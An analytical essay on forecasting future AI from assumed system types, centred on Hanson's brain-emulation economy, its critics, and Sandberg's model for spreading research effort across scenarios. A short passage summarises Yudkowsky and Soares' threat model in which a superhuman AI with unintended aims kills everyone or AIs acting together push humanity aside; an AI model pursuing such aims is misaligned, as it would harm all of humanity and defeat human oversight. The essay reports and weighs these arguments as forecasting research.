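Much therefore depends on whether desires are close to random. Gallow has defended randomness as the most natural assumption for someone who thinks we can infer nothing about a system's goals from its intelligence. But he mentions that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, and that an intelligent system may not need desires at all. Whether either is true depends on how people build the system, and he concludes that we need empirical work on what future systems are likely to want.

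### Labour that anyone can copy

One economic argument does not depend on an AI's goals. If software can do any job a person can, costs almost nothing to copy, and needs only hardware and electricity to run, then wages should fall towards the cost of the hardware and the economy should grow faster. This should be true whether the software is a brain emulation (an "em") or a neural network.

If a copy of an AI that does a bookkeeper's work costs $3 an hour to run, employers won't pay a bookkeeper much more than $3 an hour. Hanson's wage formula for ems, or brain emulations, applies this reasoning to one type of AI. Wages might take a long time to fall that far, because while chips are scarce, their owners can charge nearly as much as a human worker would cost. Wages fall to the cost of making and running the hardware only once manufacturers have built enough of it.

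Growth speeds up because investment can now buy workers. In an ordinary economy, giving the same number of workers more and more machines adds less and less output. If hardware can also do the workers' jobs, then doubling all of the hardware and other capital doubles the labour as well, and output roughly doubles as long as land, energy and raw materials don't run short. The growth rate is then:

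**growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out**

For example, if people invest 30% of output, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10% a year, and the economy doubles in about seven years. If each dollar of hardware instead produces $2 a year, but 20% of it wears out, growth is 40% and the economy doubles in about two years. Both cases satisfy the same premises, so we can't tell from the premises which to expect.

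The wage conclusion also depends on the software doing practically every job. If there are a few jobs it can't do, the fall in wages could be temporary rather than permanent. Suppose that workers earn 60% of all income, and that software takes over most jobs. Everyone moves into the remaining work, which continues to earn 10% of income however much the economy grows. If output stays the same, the average wage falls to a sixth of what it was. Once output has grown sixfold, the wage is back where it started, and it keeps rising as output grows further.

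Institutions also affect wages and incomes. A company that owns the only copy of the software could charge almost as much as a human worker, in which case wages would barely fall. A law could require doctors or judges to be human. And if most people own some of the hardware, their incomes could rise while their wages fall.

No existing type of AI clearly meets all of the premises. An em could do nearly any desk job that its original could, almost by definition, but nobody can make one. Language-model agents are easy to copy, but their abilities are uneven, and analysts disagree about whether the most capable ones are becoming more expensive to run. The argument holds for any software that is cheap to copy and run and can replace people almost everywhere. A forecaster has to look at particular types of AI to find out which software that is, or when it will exist.

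### Many paths to one endpoint

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the outcome of building superhuman AI is predictable, even though detailed forecasts are fragile. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such an AI would kill everyone. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, and their *Resources for Part II* describes the story as one possible future, not a prediction.

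*Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the book's website, explains that the book tells this story because it was plausible and easy to write, and that the story arbitrarily follows one of many routes to the same outcome. Progress might instead stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Or AI might improve gradually, with people patching each problem as it appears, until one day AIs acting together could push humanity aside. The page argues that we can predict the outcome without predicting the route if almost all routes lead there.

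This reasoning is good if almost all paths do lead there. A marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, whatever path it takes. But we know this because of gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl, and a made-up story about one marble's path would give us no more reason to believe it.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one. But if every story includes an extremely powerful AI with aims that nobody intended, the stories will end in similar ways for the same disputed reasons. They accept that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of the story. They also say that optimistic stories tend to make AI unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, that is, to give the aims its developers want. A reader who doubts their arguments won't find those stories unrealistic,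 so exchanging stories can't settle the disagreement, though it might show which step the reader rejects.

### Breadth against detail

A claim that covers more systems is usually less informative about each of them. "Labour that anyone can copy cheaply will earn little" applies to ems and many other kinds of AI. But a government forecasting how much income tax it will lose, and when, also needs to know what the software costs to run, which jobs it can't do and who owns the hardware. Any answer involves assumptions about the type of AI and the institutions around it, so the forecast doesn't cover systems that don't fit those assumptions.

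Detailed scenarios can show that a universal claim is too strong. Ems would be intelligent agents with goals, and we know a lot about the people they would copy. Most people don't try to get unlimited resources, even though almost all of them could use more. Unless running faster or making copies of themselves changes that, ems would be a counterexample to the claim that every capable agent will try to get unlimited resources.

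Universal claims can also expose mistakes in a scenario. If software that can do every job costs $3 an hour to run but most people still earn $30, the scenario's author has to explain which premise of the economic argument fails. Perhaps the law requires human workers, or one company owns the software and charges $29 an hour.

Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* suggests making plausible changes to Hanson's assumptions to see which conclusions survive. It also suggests looking for the smallest changes that would radically alter the outcome, such as those that would make lives precious. Universal claims help to choose which changes to try. If wages fall because ems can be copied cheaply and can do every job, they should also fall when ems are replaced with any other software that has both features. But the conclusions Hanson draws from ems' human motives might not hold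 for that software.

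## How assuming one type of AI allows detailed reasoning

If we know only that some future AI can do every job and costs little to copy, we can predict lower wages and faster growth, but not much else. Hanson made the much narrower assumption that the AI would consist of ems, and wrote a book of conclusions about their cities, offices, laws and love lives.

### Method and assumptions

Hanson assumes that people can make ems cheaply. He then uses standard results from physics, computer science, economics and other fields to work out what the resulting world would be like, one question at a time. Where these results don't settle a question, he picks the most likely answer, or a simple one that makes the next step easier to analyse. He combines the answers into a single scenario and tries to keep it consistent.

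Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes a passage on mental fatigue that shows how this works on a small scale. Research on human workers suggests that performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, and a six-minute break restores it. An employer of ems could instead copy a rested em, let the copy work until it tires, and then end it. Hanson concludes that many em tasks will take about an hour. We couldn't reason this way about AI in general, because we don't know whether an arbitrary AI gets tired.

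To trace what each conclusion depends on, it helps to split the scenario's assumptions into six:

1. Anyone with suitable hardware can cheaply copy an em, including its memories and skills.
2. Ems can run faster or slower than a human brain, at a cost roughly proportional to their speed.
3. Ems keep human psychology, including human habits, motives and weaknesses.
4. Nobody can usefully redesign an em, beyond a limited set of tweaks.
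5. Markets are competitive and governments regulate them lightly.
6. Other AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.

These assumptions aren't fully independent. An em starts with human psychology because it is a copy of a person, but it keeps that psychology only if nobody can change it much.

### The contract lawyer's wage

In 1994 Hanson imagined an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her spouse, job or belongings, which the original would keep. She doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, so she considers only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She decides it would be, as long as the copy can earn enough for some minimum standard of living.

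To put invented numbers on this, suppose that contract lawyers earn $50 an hour, that hardware for one em costs $5 an hour, and that she thinks a copy needs nothing else. A copy would have $45 left from each hour's pay. She might agree even if the copy started out in debt, because it could repay the loan from its earnings. Suppose also that there are 100,000 contract lawyers at first, and that their wage halves whenever their number doubles:

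| Contract lawyers | Hourly wage | Left after paying for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50 | $45 |
| 200,000 | $25 | $20 |
| 400,000 | $12.50 | $7.50 |
| 800,000 | $6.25 | $1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | $5 | $0 |

As long as the wage is above $5 an hour, she has a reason to accept another copy. Copying stops when there are a million lawyers, ten times as many as before. By then, most of the original lawyers have quit because few of them would work for $5 an hour, and most working lawyers are copies of her or of someone equally willing.

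Hanson thought that few people who would make productive ems today would work for subsistence pay. But ems who refuse to make copies don't multiply, and lenders would look for the few capable people who were willing. The argument requires enough willing people in each trade that they can't agree to keep wages up. If only one em lawyer were willing, she and her copies could stop making copies when there were 200,000 lawyers and keep earning $25 an hour.

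This may be why Hanson set conditions on his 2016 estimate that wages would fall to within a factor of four of hardware costs. The estimate applies once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful mental tweaks are available. In the example, that would mean wages of up to $20 an hour.

An em's wage has to exceed the hourly cost of her hardware partly because ems, like people, need time off. If an em works 12 hours out of 24 and runs at the same speed the rest of the time, she has to earn $10 per working hour to pay for hardware that costs $5 an hour. Employers can avoid this by using spurs, Hanson's term for copies that are made at the start of a workday and stop running by the end of it. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, although the original learns nothing from their work.

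A factor of four matters to Hanson's claim that slavery would yield little profit, though it is small for a forecast of this kind. If the wage is $5 an hour, he is right, because an owner who took all of it would only recover the cost of the hardware. If it is $20, the owner could make up to $15 an hour from each slave, or $15 million an hour from a million slaves.

The wage result also requires other AI to lag behind. If a program could draft contracts for $1 an hour, nobody would pay an em lawyer $5. Hanson recognised in 1994 that governments could also ban or limit copying. He expected that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay ems until another country developed them.

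### Speed and body size

An em with more processors can think faster, but an ordinary-sized robot body would then feel extremely slow to it. Hanson suggested that fast ems who wanted bodies could use proportionally smaller ones.

Suppose we halve a body's height and keep its materials and proportions the same. Its muscles have a quarter of the cross-section, so they pull with a quarter of the force. They also pull over half the distance, so they do an eighth of the work, but the limbs weigh an eighth as much. The limbs therefore reach the same speed, and since they have half as far to go, they finish each movement in half the time. By the same reasoning, a body 1/260 as tall finishes each movement in 1/260 of the time. Shrinking a person who is 1.8 metres tall by this factor gives a height of about 7 millimetres. Hanson gave both the 260-fold speedup and the 7-millimetre height.

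The em's computer also has to fit into its head. An em that runs twice as fast has a head with an eighth of the volume, but its computer has to do twice as many calculations per second. Each cubic millimetre has to do 16 times as much computing, so any given technology limits how small and fast such an em can be. At 260 times human speed, Hanson's figure of 10^15 instructions per second becomes 2.6 × 10^17. He also allowed 10^15 bits of fast memory, and assumed the nanomechanical computers that the engineer K. Eric Drexler had designed on paper. These would calculate with tiny moving parts. Hanson estimated that, with them, a 7 mm body could hold a fast enough brain and use about 16 watts.

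Getting rid of the heat would be hard. A body this size has a surface of roughly 27 square millimetres, so the heat leaving it would be about 600 times as intense as direct sunlight. Hanson wrote that such ems would glow "like Tinkerbell" in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. He also suggested keeping the brain elsewhere and controlling the body remotely.

This calculation mostly depends on mechanics, how much computing a brain requires and how good computers get. It doesn't involve wages or markets. But it only shows what speeds are possible for ems, and we need economics to estimate which speed they would choose.

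In the 2016 scenario, the typical em runs about 1,000 times as fast as a human. Hanson explained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that he expects the em economy to double every month, and at this speed an em experiences roughly a century in that time. After about a century, its mind is too inflexible to compete with younger workers, so it retires. If an em ran much more slowly, its job would change before its career ended.

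Ems that run much faster than humans would find it harder to talk to distant colleagues. If a person reacts in about a tenth of a second, an em at 1,000 times human speed reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so a message can reach someone 15 kilometres away and return before the em notices a delay. Hanson gives the same 15-kilometre limit for comfortable virtual meetings. This is one reason he expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities, where cooling pipes would take up about half the volume.

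When conclusions are linked like this, an error in one can spread to the rest. Hanson bases the monthly doubling on the time factories need to produce their own mass in machines, which he puts at one to three months, and on the size of earlier jumps in growth. In Econlib (2016), his colleague Bryan Caplan called the estimate the book's "single craziest claim". Caplan expected zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to limit growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled its present rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people could have made the same objection before farming or industry, and that societies eventually overcame the obstacles.

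Suppose Caplan is right, and an economy that now doubles every 15 years would double every seven and a half. An em would only have to run about 13 times as fast as a human to experience a century in one doubling, and a matching body would be about 14 centimetres tall. The calculation for the 7 mm body would still be correct, but few ems would have a reason to use one.

Other conclusions about speed don't depend on growth. Because the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, an em with very small savings can retire by slowing down. In an example from Slate Star Codex, a year at human speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. At a thousandth of human speed, it needs ten cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings covers indefinitely. The main danger is that a war or other disaster destroys its computer within a few subjective minutes, since it experiences only about a week every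 20 years.

### Training one worker and copying the result

Copying spreads the cost of training over many workers and also changes what kind of training is worth paying for. Hanson argues that employers would want workers to vary little in productivity and trainees to vary a lot.

For example, suppose that ten copies of one em train under different teachers, at $200,000 each. Their output averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the ten will produce about 115 on average. If the employer makes a million copies of that one, the training costs $2 per copy, and every copy produces 15% more than an average trainee. If the standard deviation were 20, the best would produce about 131. An employer of humans gains much less from this, because finding the best trainee gets it only one excellent worker.

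Copied workers would still need some training. Hanson noted in 1994 that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and that each job is somewhat different. A copied salesperson would know how to sell, but would have to get to know her customers. A team of copies of one person might also lack the variety of ideas that creative work needs, though he thought uniform workers could have an advantage in trades like contract law, where reputation matters. If old minds become less able to learn, the copies would have to come from a backup made before that point.

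Easy copying also makes theft more attractive. Hanson warned that an em who lost a single copy to pirates could end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". He therefore expected ems to be rather paranoid about security, and even to prefer physical skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke into them.

If employers can copy anyone, they will mostly copy the best. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a "clan", and he expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages.

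### Which result needs which assumption

| Assumption | Wages fall to near the cost of hardware | An em 260 times as fast as a human can use a 7 mm body | Employers train one em and copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap | Essential | Not needed | Essential |
| Ems can run at different speeds | Not needed | Essential | Helpful, since a fast em finishes training sooner |
| Ems keep human psychology | Enough ems must accept low pay, or owners must be able to force them | Needed only so that the em can control a humanlike body | Explains why ems need practice and become inflexible |
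| Nobody can usefully redesign ems | Not needed, though a redesign could cut the cost of hardware | A redesigned mind might need less computing | Needed, or engineers might add skills directly |
| Markets are competitive and lightly regulated | Essential | Not needed | The law must allow copying, and competition passes the savings on to customers |
| Other AI is far behind | Essential | Not needed | Essential, or nobody would want the copies |

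The body-size result has its own further assumptions about nanomechanical computers and how much computing a brain requires.

Human psychology plays a fairly small part in these three results but a much larger one in the chapters on teams, politics, religion and romance, which make up a good deal of the book. In those chapters Hanson can draw on existing social science, because ems would inherit human traits that researchers have long studied. For instance, he predicts that ems will tend to be married, religious, conscientious and early risers, because such people are more productive.

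This kind of inference can fail even if ems are just like people. Married workers might be more productive because productive people find it easier to marry. Employers would then gain nothing by choosing a married em over an equally productive single one. The studies describe which traits go together among today's workers, and the pattern could differ greatly among copies of the 1,000 most productive people.

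### Would employers choose docile ems?

Caplan's main objection is also about selection. Hanson often argues that ems will behave in a certain way because people do and ems are copies of people. Caplan replies that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. In Econlib, he asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" ones, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. If they did, he thinks most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of what happened.

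He also expects ems to be slaves. In another post on Econlib, he argues that, morality and law aside, owners' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. With copying, an owner could find out by making a few dozen copies of an em, threatening them with death, and recording what they achieve. The owner could then demand the same from all later copies on pain of torture. The argument is clever because it relies on Hanson's own assumption that copying is cheap.

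Hanson replies that analogies can hold despite a lot of variation. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, yet we still use what we know about people today to understand those men. He also says research on motivation finds that threats of pain are useful only for the most routine and physical work. Employers who want workers to be creative, take initiative or persuade others mostly use other methods.

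However, most of that research probably concerns workers who can quit. Caplan points out that free workers would leave an employer who hurt them, so the rarity of pain in modern workplaces is weak evidence about workers who can't leave. His best example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to build a bomb in time. But they may have had other motives, and according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan accepts that Soviet and Nazi slaves were usually not very productive. Neither side has evidence about skilled workers whose owners can measure their abilities by experimenting on copies.

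Hanson also replies that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or murder victims. This is a good reason to think that the first ems wouldn't start out as slaves, but later copies would have less protection, because a volunteer can get promises from the company that scans her but not from thieves who later steal a copy.

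According to Hanson, he and Caplan agree that a competitive em world would look for the most productive combination of people, tweaks, training and working habits. Hanson takes the most productive people alive today as the best evidence of what that combination would be, and says that the ones he knows aren't remotely robot-like. Caplan replies, in a passage Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, that no standard academic theory predicts whom employers would emulate, so standard theories are "not enough to even get started".

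They then tried to measure how much of the book depends on this. Caplan had said that at least 90% of the details would be wrong if employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan went through them claim by claim in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, then lowered his figure to 80%. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the 23 passages Caplan had quoted, because they involved wording, misreadings or a claim Caplan couldn't judge. He counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like, so without that view he would have disagreed with just under a third of the 19.

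This tested whether Caplan agreed with the book, not whether the book was accurate. He chose the passages himself, and the pages came from only three of the book's six parts. But if half the disagreements on five pages come from a single premise, that premise probably affects a large part of the book.

It matters much less for the three results in the table. An enslaved em would receive no wage, but its labour would still cost roughly as much as its hardware. It could use the same small body, and its owner would still want to train one em and copy it. The conclusions at risk are those that depend on what ems want, such as whom they befriend and how they organise themselves politically.

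Caplan also asked why virtual beings would gather in cities, when most social reasons for living near others no longer apply. Hanson answered that fast ems notice delays even across a city, that perhaps 20% of ems do physical work, and that all ems run on hardware that needs physical support. This answer is fairly strong if ems run at 1,000 times human speed, but weak if they run at 13 times, because ems at that speed could hold normal conversations over more than 1,000 kilometres.

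### Would ems stay human?

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, accepted that ems would start out human but doubted they would stay human. Hanson allows for a limited set of mental tweaks, and suggests that many ems might use them to suppress their sexual desires. Alexander thought employers would go much further. They could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to only the brain regions where it helps, without worrying about its effects on the heart, and restore the em from a backup if anything went wrong. They could also control an em's reward centre, so that it only ever wanted to think about its task. He expected ems to end up as parts of an economic machine, and thought they would be very unlikely to fall in love.

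Alexander also argued that tweaks would improve quickly. Brain research is slow today partly because opening someone's skull is dangerous and experimenting on people is often unethical. Researchers with access to ems could test an idea on thousands of identical copies. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two, but if he is right about speed, an em at the typical speed would experience that as one or two thousand years. His scenario requires ems to remain hard to redesign through centuries of research, even though copying makes that research much easier.

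In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that human habits exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so a competitive economy would adapt them rather than throw them out. Breaks make even motivated people more productive. A wandering mind sometimes notices a hidden problem or opportunity. Workers who look after their relationships often do better than those who attend only to their tasks, and love and sex can help people form relationships. Hanson used the example of Alexander himself, who had a demanding full-time job and also wrote long, careful essays. He doubted that drugs to make Alexander forget sex and daydream less would make him more productive.

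These are good reasons to keep human traits in an em with a long career, but they apply less well to spurs, the short-lived copies that do most of the work in Hanson's scenario. A copy that runs for an hour to draft one contract and then ends has no career to plan and little use for office friendships. Its employer could drug the copy heavily and leave the original unchanged, so the economy might contain many recognisably human ems while tweaked copies did most of the work.

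Hanson limited his claim to the early em era and said he could offer no assurances about the long term. How long ems would stay human therefore depends on how fast brain research progresses, and we can't learn much about that from social science on present-day humans.

### A second attempt: AI as ordinary software

Ems suit this method unusually well because people have studied humans for so long. Hanson next planned to apply it to a type of AI with no human psychology. In May 2015, he asked the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to fund three years of work on "AI as software".

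The funding eventually came from another organisation, Open Philanthropy. It awarded Hanson $264,525 in June 2016 and added $12,910 a year later, when releasing him from teaching became more expensive (*George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*, 2016).

He proposed to assume that human-level AI would come mainly from the steady accumulation of software tools and packages. He would also assume that their costs and value would follow the patterns of past software, and that no single company or government would dominate. He planned to predict the consequences rather than recommend policies. The study would leave out scenarios in which AI came from a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds.

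In the first year, he planned to collect models of what it costs to write, test, extend and adapt software, and of how productive programmers are. In the second, he would use those models to describe AI close to human level and work out the implications, especially for AI that itself writes software. The third year was for publishing the results, possibly as a book. As with ems, he meant to start with broad qualitative reasoning, because he found formal models slow and narrow.

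As an invented example of what this approach could produce, suppose that every occupation needs its own software package, which costs $2 billion to develop. If a package for bookkeeping saves $1 billion a year in wages, it pays for itself in two years, and companies will build it at once. If a package for restoring antique clocks saves $10 million a year, it needs 200 years to pay for itself, so nobody builds it. Automation would therefore spread one occupation at a time, starting with those with the largest wage bills. This reasoning requires no assumptions about the software's goals.

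Hanson thought the transition to human-level software would be easier to forecast than the transition to ems. An emulation that only partly works has little economic value, so the arrival of ems would be abrupt and hard to forecast, and he had mostly described what would happen afterwards. But software can be extremely useful even when it falls well short of human ability, so there would be sales, prices and job losses to measure along the way.

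Open Philanthropy didn't think the scenario was the most likely one. Its main worry was that it might later decide it could have foreseen that the scenario was very unlikely, for instance because advanced AI had turned out to be very different from other software. It still thought the work was worth the risk, partly because the study could serve as a model for analysing other scenarios.

In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson took as his baseline that future software would resemble past software. He invited readers who expected it to differ to explain how, in terms a software engineer or economist would understand, and promised to try to extend his framework to cover the most common suggestions.

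Trained neural networks make this a serious challenge. In the invented example, the savings in each occupation have to cover the cost of its own software package. If developers instead spend $2 billion training a single network that can do both bookkeeping and clock restoration, the savings from bookkeeping cover the development cost, and clock restorers may lose their jobs almost as soon as bookkeepers do. The economic method is the same, but a change in how developers make the software reverses a conclusion about who loses work and when.

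### What the software project produced

Open Philanthropy hoped for a book, but its page on the grant lists no results. Scholl and Hanson published a related study, *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, in December 2019, about seven months after the three-year budget ended. It is unclear whether the grant paid for the study.

They used 1,505 expert reports to test what predicted the level of automation in 832 types of American job between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two expert-based measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation. The 25 best predictors from a standard list of job features explained about 55%. These features made sense in terms of traditional kinds of automation, and their relationship with automation didn't change over the 20 years, but jobs came to have more of the features that suit automation.

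In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that a revolution based on a new kind of technology should change how fast automation spreads and which jobs it affects. He and Scholl had found no sign of such a revolution so far. Their finding supports his baseline up to 2019, but it doesn't show whether software would keep behaving the same way, and the data end before companies could buy agents built on large language models.

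The study is also much narrower than what Hanson proposed. It measures past automation and doesn't describe a world in which accumulated software does most of the work, so it gives little evidence that his method can produce as much detail about software as it did about ems.

I think there are reasons to expect less detail.

 

Physics and general economics apply to any type of AI, so a forecaster can still estimate what a new kind of system costs to run and how competition affects its price. But the fatigue calculation, the working lives and the predictions about marriage all came from research on humans, and no equivalent research exists for software. Evidence from decades of software projects can partly substitute for it if future AI resembles that software. Where it doesn't, as with language-model agents in at least some respects, forecasters have to wait for early versions and measure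 them.

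## When an unlikely scenario deserves study

A world of ems isn't worth describing just because Hanson can describe it in detail. After *The Age of Em* came out, he kept meeting people who were angry with him for studying the wrong scenario. They expected more familiar kinds of AI to reach human level before anyone could emulate a brain. He gave two arguments for studying ems anyway, and neither requires ems to be the most likely outcome.

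### The hundred-books argument

The shorter argument comes from his interview with Horgan. It has three premises:

1. The future is important enough to deserve a hundred books that explore scenarios.
2. If so, every scenario with at least a 1% chance of happening deserves one of them.
3. The em scenario has at least a 1% chance.

Most people could accept the premise about the future, since a hundred books is very few for such a large subject. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson asks why there are far more historians than futurists if the future matters more than the past because we can influence it. One answer is that a year of research teaches us much more about the past than about the future. That could justify having more historians, but hardly having fewer than a hundred books about the future.

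The 1% threshold is harder to defend. There will always be enough books for the scenarios that meet it, since at most a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios can each have at least a 1% chance. But the threshold makes most sense if a scenario's share of the books should match its share of the probability. If one scenario has a 50% chance and fifty others have 1% each, it isn't obvious that the fifty together deserve as many books as the likely one.

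Whether ems meet the threshold depends on when we ask. In 2016, someone with no firm view about the route to human-level AI could easily give ems a chance of a few percent. A reader in 2026 who expects language-model agents to do most jobs within ten years would find that estimate much harder to justify, because researchers would have to scan and emulate a human brain before then. A reader who thinks progress on those agents may stall for decades could still give ems a few percent.

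### The neglect argument

Hanson made his other argument in Overcoming Bias' *Idea Talkers Clump*. He estimated that human-level AI based on written code, including machine learning, got at least 100 times as much attention as ems, but he very much doubted that it was 100 times as likely to come first.

He offered a bet in which he would receive $1,000 if ems came first and pay $100 if other AI did. He would gain on average if ems had more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of coming first. The offer is weaker evidence of his confidence than a bet on next year's election would be, because it might be decades before either side collected.

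In a reply below the post, he added that an AI that started from a working simulation of a particular brain would count as an em even after substantial modification. This makes the bet's condition easier to meet than the book's scenario, which assumes that nobody can redesign ems beyond a limited set of tweaks.

Hanson also appealed to *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of study tends to add less than the one before. The first people to study a scenario can pick the easiest results. He saw little sign that this subject was one where nobody makes much progress until enough people are involved. He had noticed sharply diminishing returns even while writing his book. He concluded that if ems were only 1% as likely as other AI, much more than 1% of thinkers should still study them.

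He soon withdrew that conclusion after Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, reminded him that if the value of studying a scenario grows with the logarithm of the effort, the best amount of effort is proportional to the scenario's probability. Hanson's main comparison still holds. If other AI is ten times as likely as ems, proportional effort would give it ten times as much attention, not 100 times.

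### Sandberg's model

Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher then at Oxford, shared Hanson's intuition and tested it with a simple model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*. There are N possible scenarios, exactly one of which will happen, and scenario *i* has probability P_i. We divide one unit of effort among them, so the shares a_1 to a_N add up to 1. If scenario *j* happens, our payoff is √a_j, and our work on the other scenarios is worth nothing. So:

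**expected payoff = P_1√a_1 + P_2√a_2 + … + P_N√a_N**

At the best split, we can't gain by moving a little effort from one scenario to another, so a little extra effort must be worth the same everywhere. The slope of √a is 1/(2√a), which means that extra effort on scenario *i* raises the expected payoff at a rate of P_i/(2√a_i). For this to be equal across scenarios, √a_i has to be proportional to P_i. Squaring both sides gives:

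**a_i = P_i² ÷ (P_1² + P_2² + … + P_N²)**

Sandberg used simulations instead of this derivation. He set effort proportional to the probabilities raised to some power, tried many powers, and found that about 2 worked best.

For two scenarios with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the squares are 0.81 and 0.01, so the best shares are 0.81/0.82 and 0.01/0.82. Other splits do worse:

| How we split the effort | Likely scenario | Unlikely scenario | Expected payoff |
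|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to squared probability | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.906 |
| Everything on the likely scenario | 100% | 0% | 0.900 |
| In proportion to probability | 90% | 10% | 0.885 |
| Equally | 50% | 50% | 0.707 |

The unlikely scenario deserves some effort, but much less than its probability suggests. Ignoring it completely is better than giving it 10%.

Hanson had expected diminishing returns to spread effort more evenly than probability. They do spread it more evenly than constant returns, which would favour putting everything on the likeliest scenario. But whether the result is flatter than the probabilities depends on how quickly the returns diminish:

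| What more effort achieves | Payoff | Best share is proportional to | Split for 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the effort doubles the payoff | √a | P² | 98.8% and 1.2% |
| Each doubling of effort adds the same amount | log a | P | 90% and 10% |
| Each doubling of effort halves what we still don't know | 1 − c/a, for a small constant c | √P | 75% and 25% |

An unlikely scenario deserves a share of research effort larger than its probability only if returns to that effort diminish faster than logarithmically. Hanson's experience with his book might suggest that returns diminish this fast, but that is one author's impression of one project.

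The neglect argument also depends on the choice of curve. Suppose other AI is ten times as likely as ems and has received 100 times the effort. With logarithmic returns, the value of another hour is proportional to the scenario's probability divided by the effort so far, so an hour on ems is worth ten times as much as an hour on other AI. With square-root returns, we divide by the square root of the effort, which is ten times as large for other AI. This cancels other AI's higher probability, so an hour is worth the same on either, and the imbalance that Hanson complained about would be the best possible split.

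If other AI is fifty times as likely as ems, an hour spent studying ems is still worth twice as much as an hour spent on other AI, assuming logarithmic returns. With square-root returns, it is worth only a fifth as much. Someone who accepts all of Hanson's estimates could therefore still reject his conclusion.

### When the probabilities are guesses

So far the model assumes we know the probabilities. Sandberg thought this was its main fault, since nobody knows the chances of ems or an alien invasion.

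Sandberg first considered the worst case, in which our estimates are unrelated to the real probabilities. The best policy is then to spread effort evenly across the scenarios. The formula for known probabilities gives the same answer, because someone with no information should treat all the scenarios as equally likely, and equal probabilities have equal squares. He noted that the loss from concentrating effort anyway is fairly small. Most people who concentrate on one scenario gain little, but a few happen to choose the right one and are praised for studying it in such detail.

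He then mixed the true probabilities with noise. The best power was still about 2 when the mixture was half truth. Below that, it fell roughly in proportion to the share of truth, reaching about 1 at a quarter. A forecaster whose probabilities are three-quarters noise should therefore divide effort roughly in proportion to them, and one whose probabilities are even noisier should divide it more evenly.

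We could also use some of our effort to estimate the probabilities better, but Sandberg found this surprisingly inefficient. With two scenarios and a random split of probability between them, dividing effort equally gives an average payoff of about 0.71, while the best division, based on exact knowledge of the probabilities, gives about 0.8. If learning the probabilities took more than about a fifth of our effort, we would do worse than if we had divided all of it equally. Research into probabilities therefore deserves a modest share of effort when it is easy, and little or none when it is hard.

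Sandberg concluded that Hanson was right. There are many possible futures, and extra work on most kinds of forecast soon adds little, so he thought it rational to cluster less on favourite scenarios and explore as many as feasible. However, his argument relies on our not knowing how likely each scenario is. If we knew, the square-root returns he assumed would favour clustering on the likelier ones.

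The conclusion therefore depends on how much we know at the time. Nearly a third of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 thought that completely unknown methods might contribute to human-level AI, so there was a good case then for spreading effort widely. By 2026 the leading companies had all invested mostly in large language models. Anyone who thinks these models will lead to AGI should now concentrate much more of their effort on them. Sandberg's advice still mostly applies to people who expect AGI to need an unknown kind of breakthrough.

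### Two similar arguments from alignment research

Alignment researchers also have to decide what kind of AI to prepare for. Hanson (2015) explained in *AI as Software Broad Analysis* why it helps to be specific. We would like safety measures that work in every context, but they can require a lot of resources, and knowing more about the context lets us target measures that require fewer.

In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for working on what he called "prosaic AGI", meaning AI that can do what humans do but is built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought the chance of it was more than 10%, and that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

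A 10% chance alone wouldn't justify the largest share. Christiano added that researchers could start immediately, because they could already write code that might produce such a system given enough computing power. He also expected many of the conclusions to hold even if AGI turned out to be a different type of system, because it would probably use some of the same techniques and so raise some of the same problems.

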